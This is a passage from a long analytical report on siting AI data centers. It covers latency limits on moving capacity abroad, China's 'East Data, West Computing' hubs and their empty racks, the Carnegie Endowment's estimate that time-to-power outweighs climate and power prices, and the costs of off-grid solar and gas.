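The 34–67 GW of avoided transmission capacity comes from a different comparison, in which utilities build new lines to the hubs. The main estimate assumes each line would be 200 km long. At Mott MacDonald's average of £1,190 per megawatt and kilometer for ordinary British overhead lines, the avoided lines would cost about £8 billion to £16 billion over their lifetimes. This saving can't be added to the construction saving, because a data center with its own power plant doesn't also need the new line.

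Compared with "local energy expansion", the move cuts yearly emissions from new data centers by 38%, from 184.9 to 114.8 million tons of carbon dioxide. Electricity costs fall by 17–20%.

None of the construction costs include chips, servers or network equipment, which cost more than the building. Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW project has about 7.5 GW of IT load and about $150 billion worth of chip racks, or $20 per watt of IT load. It also quotes a typical price of $12 per watt for an ordinary data center. With these figures, the saving looks like this:

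| Cost per watt of IT load | Crowded hub, own power plant | Crowded hub, grid connection | New location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $17.7 | $12 | $9.6 |
| Chip racks | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $37.7 | $32 | $29.6 |
| Saving from moving | 21% | 7.5% | |

The comparison is rough because the $12 and $9.6 figures come from different sources, but the 46% saving on the building amounts to about 21% of the cost of an AI project. That would fall to 14% if the owner replaced the chips once at the same price. The electricity saving is even smaller. A site with 1 GW of servers and a PUE of 1.10 would pay about $720 million a year for power at 7.5 cents, so it would save $125 million to $147 million a year, compared with $20 billion for the chips.

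For an AI company, then, the main attraction of moving is probably the earlier start. The study doesn't estimate what a year's delay costs the owner. Its penalty for delayed capacity is there to make the program place as much as it can.

### Emissions depend on the destination

Most of the emissions saving comes from moving American data centers to Canada, which cuts 54.4 million tons a year because Canada's grid is much cleaner. Moving capacity from central and western Europe to the Nordic countries saves another 20.9 million tons. But moving data centers from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million tons, and moving them to the Middle East adds 1.4 million, because the program selects sites for low cost and some cheap places burn a lot of fossil fuel.

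Sending the data accounts for 13.1 million tons, or about 11%, of the remaining emissions. That is far more than sending text replies would cause, probably in large part because the study covers all data centers, including those that handle video and ordinary cloud services.

A bigger problem is that clean electricity in Canada or Norway often has other uses. The Champlain Hudson line is supposed to deliver 10.4 TWh a year to New York City, which has relied more on gas since the Indian Point nuclear plant closed. If that power replaces gas generation, it avoids roughly 4 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. A data center in Quebec that used the same hydropower would look almost free of emissions, but New York's gas plants would keep running. Qu and colleagues attribute the Canadian saving to the difference between the two countries' average grid emissions, which doesn't capture this effect.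 Their 38% figure is most convincing where the power would otherwise go to waste or where new wind and solar plants come with the data center.

Fiber also can't replace every power line. The 1,250 MW that now reaches New York powers servers, but also elevators, subways and refrigerators that have to stay in the city.

### The 100-millisecond rule

The study assumes that most computing can move as long as a user's request and the reply take no more than 100 milliseconds in total. Light needs 0.010 milliseconds for each kilometer of fiber, counting both directions. Cables don't run in straight lines, so the researchers multiply the distance by 1.2. They also add 5 milliseconds for processing:

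0.010 × 1.2 × distance + 5 ≤ 100

distance ≤ 95 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 7,900 km

Luleå is about 6,500 km from Northern Virginia in a straight line, so the rule gives 0.012 × 6,500 + 5 = 83 milliseconds. By this test, a data center in northern Sweden could serve users in Virginia.

Actual networks are slower. The table compares the rule with Microsoft's June 2025 figures for the median round-trip time between its cloud regions, adding the same 5 milliseconds for processing. Microsoft's Swedish region is near Gävle, about 600 km south of Luleå but about as far from Virginia as Luleå is.

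| Route | Straight-line distance | By the study's rule | Measured, plus 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia–Toronto | 540 km | 11 ms | 25–26 ms |
| Northern Virginia–Frankfurt | 6,550 km | 84 ms | 98–99 ms |
| Northern Virginia–Gävle | 6,500 km | 83 ms | 120–121 ms |
| Paris–Abu Dhabi | 5,200 km | 68 ms | 118 ms |

Virginia to Sweden and Paris to Abu Dhabi both fail the test, although both distances are well within 7,900 km. Frankfurt and Gävle are equally far from Virginia, but the round trip to Gävle takes over 20 milliseconds longer, so the cable route matters as well as the distance. The routes also change. Microsoft measured 114 to 117 milliseconds between its Virginia and Swedish regions in June 2025, up from 99 to 111 a year earlier. A factor of 1.2 is too low for these routes. Virginia to Gävle would need a factor of almost 1.8, which would shorten the reach to about 5,400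 km.

The latency error affects where the capacity goes more than it affects the study's main result. Qu and colleagues also tried a limit of 50 milliseconds, which reduces the reach to 3,750 km, and the capacity left without a connection grew by only about 3%. Canada, the most popular destination, is close enough to most American hubs to meet either limit. Europe's data centers could still move to Scandinavia, but much of the work that the fast-growth scenario sends from Europe to the Gulf would be too slow by the study's own standard.

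The 100-millisecond limit isn't a natural boundary either, since a chatbot's users wouldn't notice another 20 milliseconds.

### How much of the work can move

Qu and colleagues sort computing by how sensitive it is to delay. They assume that a tenth of the work on ordinary servers, and a quarter of the work on the accelerated servers used for AI, can run anywhere in the world and at any hour. Since they attribute 15% of data center electricity to accelerated servers, these assumptions give the following shares:

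| Kind of work | Approximate share | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Fully flexible | 12% | Anywhere |
| Somewhat sensitive to delay | 83% | Within the 100-millisecond limit |
| Highly sensitive, such as robot control | 5% | Near the user |

The model allows 95% of all computing to leave its home region. Adjusting the shares barely changes the result. A 10% change in the share of work that tolerates delay alters the delayed capacity by less than 1.8%.

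That test doesn't settle whether the 83% can move. The model counts each use of a service as one request and one reply. This is close to how a chatbot works, but many business programs make hundreds of requests in a row to a database or another program. Each request would have to wait for a round trip, the same delay that makes cloud providers keep their data centers close together. A company could avoid this by moving the database and everything else that uses it, but that is much harder than sending chatbot requests abroad.

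The assumption is therefore safer for AI than for data centers in general. AI is also likely to make up more of the work in data centers built by 2030 than the 15% in the study. Software agents are a partial exception, because an agent that looks something up in a company's files fifty times makes fifty round trips.

Climate policy affects the results much more than latency does. Strict climate policies delay more capacity because additional wind and solar power requires more transmission, which leaves less room for data centers. India, Japan and South Africa are especially sensitive to this, while France and Norway hardly change. In all these tests, capacity still leaves the United States and Europe.

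### Data laws, chips and local consent

The program can send work across any border within limits on power, money and latency. Qu and colleagues excluded countries where investors were unlikely to recover their costs, but they did not account for energy security or data security. They write that the plan depends on governments removing barriers to cross-border data flows and data centers.

How much this matters depends on the route. A German company can move its customer records to Norway fairly easily, because Norway applies the EU's data protection law. Sending them to the Gulf requires extra legal safeguards, and some government or health records can't leave the country at all. Similarly, American export controls on chips are a much smaller obstacle in Canada than on the Arabian Peninsula or in China, where the model also places some of the relocated capacity.

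The places that would receive the most data centers may not want them. Norway and Sweden take 23% of the moved capacity in the slow-growth scenario, and in late 2026 both countries paused new grid commitments for large data centers until mid-2027. The pauses don't rule out the study's plan for the region, since more than 60% of the new Nordic capacity in the model has its own power supply, and Sweden's pause exempts such projects. But people also object to wind farms, and the model checks only whether land is suitable, not whether neighbors will accept a project or how long permits will take.

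Canada would have to accept even more. If 10% of the 946 TWh that the IEA expects data centers to use in 2030 were delayed, Canada's 47% share would come to a constant load of about 5 GW. This estimate is rough because the 47% comes from a scenario with slower growth than the IEA's main forecast. Data centers also rarely run at full load, so Canada would need to connect more than 5 GW of capacity. For comparison, Alberta has limited new large connections to 1.2 GW through 2028, and Quebec allocated less than 1 GW in its first round. Canada could host 5 GW by 2030 only if its provinces approved much more capacity or developers built many of their own power plants.

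An American company could avoid crossing a border. Epoch AI identified 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, because many of them run only when demand is high. Together they could supply over 10 GW. A 4,800 km fiber network would connect data centers next to the plants for about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Epoch AI tested this plan on the hardest case, a single training run shared by all 23 sites. Each site would process part of a batch of data for about five seconds, and then the sites would combine their results in about 220 milliseconds. Training would take at most 5% longer than on one campus.

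The plants' spare capacity disappears on the hottest and coldest days, when everyone else needs it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could take another 76 GW of data centers if they agreed to cut back for about 22 hours a year. But the electricity would come from gas, so this option loses most of the climate benefit of moving to Canada. The owners of these plants may also be unwilling to supply that much power. Epoch AI expects companies to keep building the largest single campuses they can, because one site is simpler to run. It expects them to spread a training run over several sites only when they can't get enough power in one place.

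## China's "East Data, West Computing" program: siting by state plan

In February 2022, China's government approved eight national computing hubs and ten data center clusters to relieve the crowded coastal cities. The program, called "East Data, West Computing", moves data instead of electricity. Companies in Shanghai or Shenzhen send data inland to be processed in data centers near wind farms, solar parks and dams. Officials have since had more trouble finding customers for the western data centers than getting them built.

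### Eight hubs, ten clusters

A hub is a region to which the government steers large data centers, and a cluster is a specific zone inside it. A company release on Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, lists the ten clusters. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, and other ministries set out the division of work in their 2021 plan for the hubs.

| Hub | Clusters | Intended work |
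|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Mainly for users in the region |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demonstration zone near Shanghai; Wuhu | Mainly for users in the region |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | Mainly for users in the region |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Mainly for users in the region |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Work from the whole country that can wait |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Work from the whole country that can wait |
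| Gansu | Qingyang | Work from the whole country that can wait |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Work from the whole country that can wait |

The planners meant to move only some computing west, namely work that can wait, like back-office processing, offline analysis and backup storage. They wanted the most urgent work, such as high-frequency trading and connected cars, to stay inside the cities. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* (Irene and Nick, 2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that only four of the eight hubs are remote.

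When the program started, the east had about 80% of China's computing capacity and the west about 70% of its renewable energy. An NDRC official said that large-scale building in the east was unsustainable because land and energy were running short, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs*. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that investment was expected to exceed 400 billion yuan (about $63 billion at the time) a year for five years.

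Gui'an, in hilly Guizhou, also has a mild climate, with an average temperature of 15 °C, and Huawei cools its data center there largely with outdoor air. A Huanqiu feature on the 2022 launch reports a PUE of 1.12 for the site and estimates that at full load it would use about 1 TWh a year less than one at the national standard of 1.35. That saving implies about 500 MW of servers running all year, so a half-empty site would save about half as much.

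### The targets

In July 2024 the NDRC and three other agencies tightened the program's rules in an action plan for greener data centers. The table compares the main targets with the latest figures:

| Measure | Target | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in use | 65% in the hubs (2022); 60% nationally by the end of 2025 | 71.4% nationally, June 2026 |
| PUE | 1.2 for hub projects, 1.25 for other large new sites, below 1.5 on average | 1.34 on average at very large sites, end of 2025 |
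| One-way latency | 20 ms for clusters, 10 ms inside cities | about 4 ms between Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and Beijing |
| Share of new capacity built in the hubs | over 60% by the end of 2025 | no figure |
| Renewable power at new hub sites | over 80% by the end of 2025 | no figure |

The 65% target comes from BestHub, a technology site. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) cites the National Data Administration for the latest PUE, and Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) cites the industry ministry for the 71.4% figure. The average PUE of 1.34 includes older sites, so it doesn't show whether new ones meet their limits.

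Chinese officials usually measure utilization as the number of racks in use divided by all racks, according to an official glossary of data center terms. A hall with 600 of its 1,000 racks in use has a rate of 60%, even if the servers in them are mostly idle. In principle, the 2024 plan bars new clusters and large data centers from any city whose existing ones have fewer than half their racks in use after a year of operation.

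### Power lines and fiber lines

China also sends western electricity east. One ultra-high-voltage direct-current line carries up to 12 GW about 3,300 km, from Xinjiang in the far northwest to Anhui, near Shanghai. Sun Wei, an NDRC official, compared the computing program with the west–east power transmission scheme, according to Xinhua Silk Road.

Moving data centers west can't replace the lines because data centers use too little of China's electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, maps more than 1,000 facilities and puts China's data center capacity at just over 24 GW, about as much as two of those lines carry. The IEA estimates that data centers used 102 TWh in 2024, about 1% of China's electricity. A 2025 Huanqiu report gave a forecast of 4% for 2025, but even at that share, factories, homes and railways in the east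 would need the rest. The grid companies plan to spend more than 5 trillion yuan (about $746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years.

Data centers can use power that transmission lines can't carry away. According to Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, two of the regions where grid operators most often turn down wind and solar plants for lack of demand. The government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for planners to match computing's electricity demand with clean power, in part through "green direct connection", which links data centers directly to clean energy. Ma thinks Beijing also wants a domestic use for its solar industry's output, because rising exports are causing resentment abroad.

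*Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2025) compares the two routes within this program and finds that moving the data saves energy but doesn't always cut emissions. The benefit varies greatly from one route to another, and one comparison showed no economic gain. One likely reason for the mixed emissions result is that some of the receiving regions, above all Inner Mongolia, burn a lot of coal. A server that moves there and runs on ordinary grid power may cause more emissions than it did on the coast.

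### Buildings without customers

China had roughly 5 million standard racks when the program began and more than 13.73 million at the end of 2025. Chinese statisticians count a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so the later figure would be about 34 GW, well above the 24 GW that Everlyn and colleagues found in a building-by-building survey. Some of the gap probably comes from small server rooms that the survey didn't cover.

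Many of the new racks stood empty. Irene and Nick cite a report in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* on an AI computing center more than 20 km outside a western city. Servers filled less than half of its racks and ran at less than 30% of capacity. The center was therefore doing less than 15% of the work it could have done, but it cost more than 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million) a year to run.

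Signal travel time accounts for little of the lack of customers, though latency is the usual explanation. Gui'an is about 1,500 km from Shanghai. Even if the cable route were 1.8 times as long, the worst detour among the international routes Microsoft measured, a signal would arrive in about 14 milliseconds, within the planners' limit of 20. Eastern companies still hesitate to move their work, according to a March 2026 report in a newspaper under the industry ministry. The delay does matter for business programs that make long chains of requests. Long-distance network fees also deter customers, and the 2021 plan called for lower ones.

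A second reason is that the west built the wrong kind of capacity. The same newspaper reported that some western hubs still had mostly general-purpose servers, while customers wanted AI chips. So China can have many empty racks and still be short of AI capacity, as Everlyn and colleagues describe. A hall designed for racks of a few kilowatts can't take AI racks that draw 100 kW or more until its owner replaces much of the power supply and cooling. The chips are also hard to get, because American export controls block the best ones and Chinese factories can't make enough to replace them. Experienced staff are also scarce in the west. In 2021, 87.5% of China's data center specialists worked in the north, east and south of the country.

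Local governments made the surplus worse. *China Economic Weekly* found in February 2025 that regions from Ningxia to Guizhou had rushed to build AI computing parks, some in the hope that tenants would follow. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 such centers in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. The NDRC's 2021 plan had warned against this kind of rush. But construction counts as growth immediately, and local officials can arrange land, electricity and permits for a data center even though they can't make companies in cities like Shanghai rent space in it.

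The demand that moved most readily came from the state or could tolerate delay. State Power Investment Corporation, a large state-owned utility, opened a data center in Gui'an with 1,450 racks and moved its Beijing data center there in June 2024. In November 2025 only 35% of the racks were in use, according to Guiyang Evening News (2025). The company expected to reach 70% by the end of 2026 by closing its regional subsidiaries' server rooms and moving them to Gui'an. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, has tendered for technicians to maintain its AI cluster at a data center in Gui'an, more than 700 km away. Commercial work that can tolerate delay has also gone to Gui'an, where a computing center provided the rendering power for over 40% of the effects shots in the film *Ne Zha 2*.

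### What an empty rack costs

The NDRC justified the program partly by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data center's operating costs. Operating costs exclude the building and the chips. A ChinaTalk analyst put electricity at only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW AI facility over three years.

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing, shows how much utilization matters. Electricity there costs 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) estimates that this saves a 1 GW data center 5 billion yuan (about $745 million) a year. That saving is probably close to the best case, since it implies a price gap of around 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI puts the cost of a 221 MW Ulanqab campus owned by the data center company VNET at $8.4 billion. At that rate, 1 GW would cost about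 $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years.

The saving on electricity is therefore about a tenth of the yearly cost of the equipment. If the remote site got about a tenth less work than the same machines would get near the coast, that would cancel the saving. A site running at 15% of its capacity loses far more than it saves on electricity.

### Ulanqab and the turn to AI

Ulanqab is filling up because AI training suits the west much better than ordinary business software does. Caixin Global calls the city China's largest base for AI computing, ahead of Zhangjiakou. Its average temperature is 4.3 °C, and natural cooling is enough for nearly ten months a year, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second)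 by August 2026. That would be about a sixth of China's AI computing capacity in June, if both figures count the same kind of computing.

Irene and Nick's ranking of provinces by computing capacity, based on data published in 2025, puts Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu at the top. Of the four remote hubs, it includes only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Inner Mongolia's growth since then suggests that calling the program "fake" is too strong. But Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, also fits their main argument that most new capacity goes to cheap land within reach of a big city. Its network delay to Beijing is about 4 milliseconds, so a company can train models in Ulanqab and also serve many of its users from there. Gansu and Ningxia, the other two remote hubs, don't have that advantage.

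Hosting the data centers has drawbacks. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) raises the question of water in drought-prone Ulanqab. According to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026), local people in Guizhou have gained jobs and better infrastructure, but researchers describe the economic benefits as limited, and local debt is high. Wang Jiandong, quoted by China Securities Journal (2022), wanted eastern and western cities to share tax revenue and credit for economic growth, because western cities supply the energy while much of the value appears elsewhere.

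Dong, Dong and Ma (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion. They compared listed Chinese companies from 2014 to 2023 and found that the program increased companies' use of data, helped regional growth and lowered carbon intensity. But they measured the use of data by using language models to analyze annual reports, so some of the measured increase may be companies repeating the government's vocabulary. The study period also ends before most of the construction for AI.

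### Reselling spare capacity

Since 2025 the government has concentrated more on getting existing machines used. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research academy under the industry ministry, said in September 2026 that attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies can find and use them, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The main tool is a national network of exchanges for computing capacity, which the official design for the exchanges describes roughly as follows:

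1. A company with spare capacity registers it at a regional or industry exchange.
2. The exchange gives the capacity an identifier in a standard format, so that any other exchange can recognize it.
3. It passes the information to a national exchange, which keeps an overview of the whole country.
4. A buyer enters what a job needs, and the software recommends a site and a network route. The exchange then handles the sale and sends the job there.

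The ministry has approved 17 regional exchanges. The three state telecom companies and the provincial power grid will jointly operate Guizhou's exchange, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). More than 70 data links now connect the hubs with major regions. Under its interconnection plan, the ministry aims to connect most of the country's public computing capacity by 2028.

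An exchange can fill idle servers only if they suit the job. It can't turn general-purpose servers into AI chips, and software written for Nvidia's chips usually needs rewriting before it runs well on Huawei's. The 71.4% utilization rate is above the government's target, but the AI boom is a likelier cause than the exchanges, which are too new to explain much of it. The rate is also a national average, so it doesn't show how full the remote hubs are.

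China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, and the government wants 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030. Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 GW of further data centers with scheduled completion dates and another 30 GW of announced projects. To limit speculation, the government now requires large projects to get national approval before construction, according to China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026).

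### Eight hubs under one government

Spreading data centers over eight regions protects China against some physical risks. An earthquake in Sichuan or a grid failure near Beijing would leave most of the other hubs running. But this arrangement doesn't protect users against a decision by the Chinese government, because the same authorities approve the projects and write the data rules for every hub. State telecom companies still own about a third of the capacity. Central control was part of the program's purpose. Three months before the launch, Xi Jinping called for "secure and controllable" digital infrastructure (Opalinski 2026, *Données à l'Est, calcul à l'Ouest*).

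A foreign company that worries about Chinese law gains nothing if its provider moves its data from Shanghai to Guizhou. A Chinese company can't escape American export controls by building in Ningxia either. It has to go abroad, and many do. Everlyn and colleagues expect China's largest cloud companies to double their leased overseas data center capacity to nearly 4 GW between 2026 and 2029, not counting the hundreds of thousands of GPUs they rent from Western cloud providers.

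## The Carnegie model: what climate, power prices and delay are each worth

A developer choosing between northern Sweden and Texas must weigh cold air and cheap electricity against how soon each place can supply power. The Carnegie Endowment's June 2026 study, by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy, uses a financial model to put a dollar value on each of these factors.

The Carnegie model compares the same 100 MW AI data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. In the model, a large cloud company pays for the site out of its own profits and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is rented 70% of the time, which brings in nearly $200 million a month once the site is full. Rents fall as newer chips appear,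 and the owner replaces the chips every four years. After twelve years, the model values the site at eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization.

The Carnegie model discounts future income and costs by 6% a year, so a dollar earned a year from now is worth about 94 cents today. The Carnegie Endowment calls the discounted income minus all discounted costs the life cycle value, which is about $10 billion for an American site.

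The researchers then changed one input at a time for the American site. The last column of the table shows how long a delay would cause the same loss, at the model's rate of $543 million per year of delay.

| Change | Loss | Same loss as a delay of |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | 12 months |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 10 months |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | 7–8 months |
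| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million | 5 months |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million | 4 months |
| Hot climate instead of one like Finland's | $60 million | 1–1.5 months |

Short delays cost slightly more per month. A three-month delay costs $178 million, and at that rate the climate penalty equals the cost of a one-month delay. At the monthly rate for a one-year delay, it equals the cost of nearly six weeks. The difference is an artifact of the model, which discounts in whole years, so a longer delay can push the chip purchase into a later, cheaper year.

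Even $60 million probably overstates the value of a cold climate. If all of it comes from extra electricity, the hot site uses about 14% more than the cool one, a PUE gap of roughly 0.15. A gap of 0.04, the largest between Google's sites in Singapore and Hamina, would cost about $15 million over the life of the site, as much as a ten-day delay.

The model leaves out the extra servers that a lower PUE allows on a limited grid connection. On a 115 MW connection, lowering the PUE from 1.15 to 1.11 makes room for another 3.6 MW of servers. At $100 million of life cycle value per megawatt, they are worth about $360 million, or as much as eight months of delay costs. However, better equipment can often achieve the same reduction without a colder site.

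### What a delay costs in the model

A one-year delay reduces the project's value by about 5.5%, almost exactly the effect of one year of discounting at 6%. This is because the owner still gets twelve years of income, but everything starts a year later.

The $543 million figure leaves out two costs of waiting that the researchers describe. A developer that has borrowed money pays interest while the site stands idle, and its lender may renegotiate or withdraw. An AI company also loses a year of training and research, which could leave it with a weaker model and fewer customers. For a company in a close race, a year's delay may cost far more.

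In the model, the 2024 electricity price gap between Luleå and Malmö would be worth roughly $165 million over the life of the site, about as much as a delay of three to four months would cost. Sweden's pause on large new connections lasts almost seven months, which would cost a waiting developer more than $300 million.

Losing the usual state tax incentives costs a developer as much as a delay of seven or eight months, which is much shorter than the years-long wait for the grid in Northern Virginia. Shortening that wait by a year could be worth more to developers than a full set of tax breaks, and would cost the state much less.

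### Why most local costs matter little

Most of the capital cost of an AI data center is equipment that costs about the same everywhere. The Carnegie Endowment cites a Bank of America estimate that servers, chips and network equipment make up about 80% of the total. Epoch AI puts the share nearer 70%, or $30 billion of the $44 billion needed to build a gigawatt of server capacity. Land is about 1%. Construction and labor cost much less in India than in the United States, but the saving applies only to the smaller part of the total, and the cost of India's slower projects outweighs it.

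Electricity also costs little compared with the chips. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100 MW for a month costs about $5.5 million, less than 3% of monthly revenue in the first months. That share grows as the chips age, because the researchers expect that monthly revenue could fall to tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces them. At $50 million, the same bill would be 11% of revenue. Over the life of an American site, they estimate that electricity costs less than 5% of revenue under their own assumptions and generally less than 10%.

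A separate cost model by Epoch AI gives similar results. It estimates that owning and running a 1 GW data center in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the price of the buildings and chips. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and 71% utilization.

The conclusion that delay matters most is weaker, however, where power is more expensive than in the United States. The researchers note that industrial electricity costs about three times as much in the United Kingdom. Since doubling the American price costs $441 million, tripling it would cost about $880 million. British projects take ten months longer than American ones, which costs about $450 million. By this estimate, expensive electricity costs a British site more than the longer wait does.

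### How long each country takes

The researchers define time to power as the time from a project's approval to the first operation of its chips:

| Country | Time to power |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

Most of the other countries take two to three years. These times exclude early planning, since they start when a developer has its main permits and a confirmed source of power. Each figure also averages projects that wait for the grid and projects that start on their own generators, which is why Germany's figure is 42 months even though some German sites wait seven years for a connection.

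The American estimate is the best supported. It is based on 20 large projects tracked by Epoch AI, in which sites with their own power took 13 months on average and sites on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues are growing and the tracked projects may be unusually fast. They have less confidence in their estimates for the other countries. The estimate for India's grid relies mainly on two projects by one company, and the UAE's relies largely on a single campus that was still under construction.

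These times largely determine the ranking. The UAE comes first, with a life cycle value 3.5% above that of the United States, which is second. Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany is last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the other four, while a nine-month speedup would put it first. These rankings leave out the war in the Gulf, which the researchers model separately.

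The leading countries are so close together that a change of a few months in any of the uncertain time estimates could reorder the top five. If a 5.5% loss moves the United States from second place to fifth, then Finland, Canada and India must be within 5.5% of it. The UAE's two-month head start explains only about one percentage point of its lead, so lower costs or taxes probably account for the rest.

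Differences in revenue could change the ranking even more. In the model, 5% more revenue raises life cycle value by 8.5%. When the researchers checked what Google and Amazon charge to rent slightly older chips, prices in most countries were within a 10% band, but South Korea's were 23% higher. If the whole site earned 23% more, its value would rise by nearly 40%, several times what South Korea loses by being 16 months slower than the United States. Those prices apply to cloud customers rather than training, and new data centers could bring them down. Even so, South Korea may be a much better location than its place in the lower half of the table suggests.

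### Gas plants beside the data center

American projects are fast partly because many generate their own electricity at first. Developers install gas turbines or large gas engines next to the halls and run the servers on them until the grid connection arrives. The generators can then serve as backup. If a site that does this takes 18 months to open and one that waits for the grid takes 30, on-site power brings the opening forward by a year, which is worth about $540 million in the model. Even if turbines cost twice as much, the owner would lose only $168 million.

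Permits can also come quickly. Texas approved ten gas turbines for Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in the state, on January 22, 2025, 11 days after the application. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that without on-site power, American timelines would be closer to Germany's.

On-site gas has several limits:

- Equipment is scarce. Industry analysts told the researchers that turbines of about 50 MW or more take two to three years to arrive, or longer. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.
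- The electricity usually costs more than grid power, because a single site has to buy spare machines and batteries in case a generator fails.
- The plants emit carbon dioxide and local pollutants. One that Google is building for a data center in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide a year than the city of San Francisco.
- The approach suits sites of a few hundred megawatts. Contractors have little experience running several gigawatts without the grid.

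For these reasons, the researchers see on-site gas as a bridge to a grid connection for most projects. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast a much larger role for on-site power. They expect it to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028, because the grid will have no spare capacity left by 2027. They report that developers have got around the turbine shortage by buying engines and fuel cells from other manufacturers. Their forecast depends on how many announced sites companies build.

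Customers' growing tolerance for downtime supports their case. A traditional data center aims to run for 99.999% of the year, which allows about five minutes of downtime. Reaching that without the grid takes a lot of spare equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that AI companies now accept lower reliability, and that many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for 99%, which allows up to 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. Meta has designed its campus in Ohio never to connect to the regional grid.

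### Solar panels, batteries and the value of lost computing

Developers could also cover land with solar panels and batteries and stay off the grid. Newkirk and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, asked in November 2026 when this would pay. (Carnegie Mellon has no connection with the Carnegie Endowment's model.) They compared four ways to power 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which need a supply of about 131 MW, at 4,317 locations in the continental United States:

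1. Solar panels and batteries with conventional alternating-current wiring.
2. Solar panels and batteries with direct-current wiring, which loses less energy because panels, batteries and chips all use direct current.
3. A gas plant off the grid, with diesel backup.
4. A grid connection.

Each off-grid system had to meet the full demand in at least 99% of the hours of a year. To compare a slow, cheap option with a fast, expensive one, the researchers added the value of the computing lost while waiting to the cost of the energy:

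speed-adjusted cost = (construction and running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The Carnegie model discounts every term at 7% a year and values lost computing at $2.40 per chip per hour, the market rent for an H100. At that price, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year loses $2.1 billion worth of computing. The electricity to run them for that year would cost about $66 million at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

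Solar power is expensive when it has to keep a data center running through cloudy weeks. In West Texas the direct-current solar system costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. For this data center the difference comes to about $190 million a year. But the solar system takes only 24 months to build. Where a grid connection takes five years, the solar site can start three years earlier. Those three years are worth $6.3 billion before discounting, enough to cover the extra electricity cost for 33 years. Where a grid connection takes three years, as in East Texas, the solar site gains one year, which covers the extra cost for only 11 years, and the grid is the better choice.

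If the cost excludes the value of lost computing, the grid is generally the cheapest of the four. If the cost includes it, and a gas plant takes four years to build, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If the gas plant takes three years, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. The cost of solar depends more on the worst stretch of bad weather than on total sunshine, because the batteries have to last through that stretch. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive almost the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

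The 85% figure depends on which competitors the study includes. Newkirk and colleagues left out gas engines and fuel cells, which many developers now buy. If an American site can start on such equipment in 18 months, as the Carnegie Endowment estimates, the solar site would open half a year later than the American one instead of two years earlier. The solar results also assume that developers can easily buy hundreds or thousands of acres, and that manufacturers can supply direct-current equipment, some of which isn't yet on the market. On the other hand, the study may understate the cost of grid power, because its price leaves out the new lines and substations that a large customer may require.

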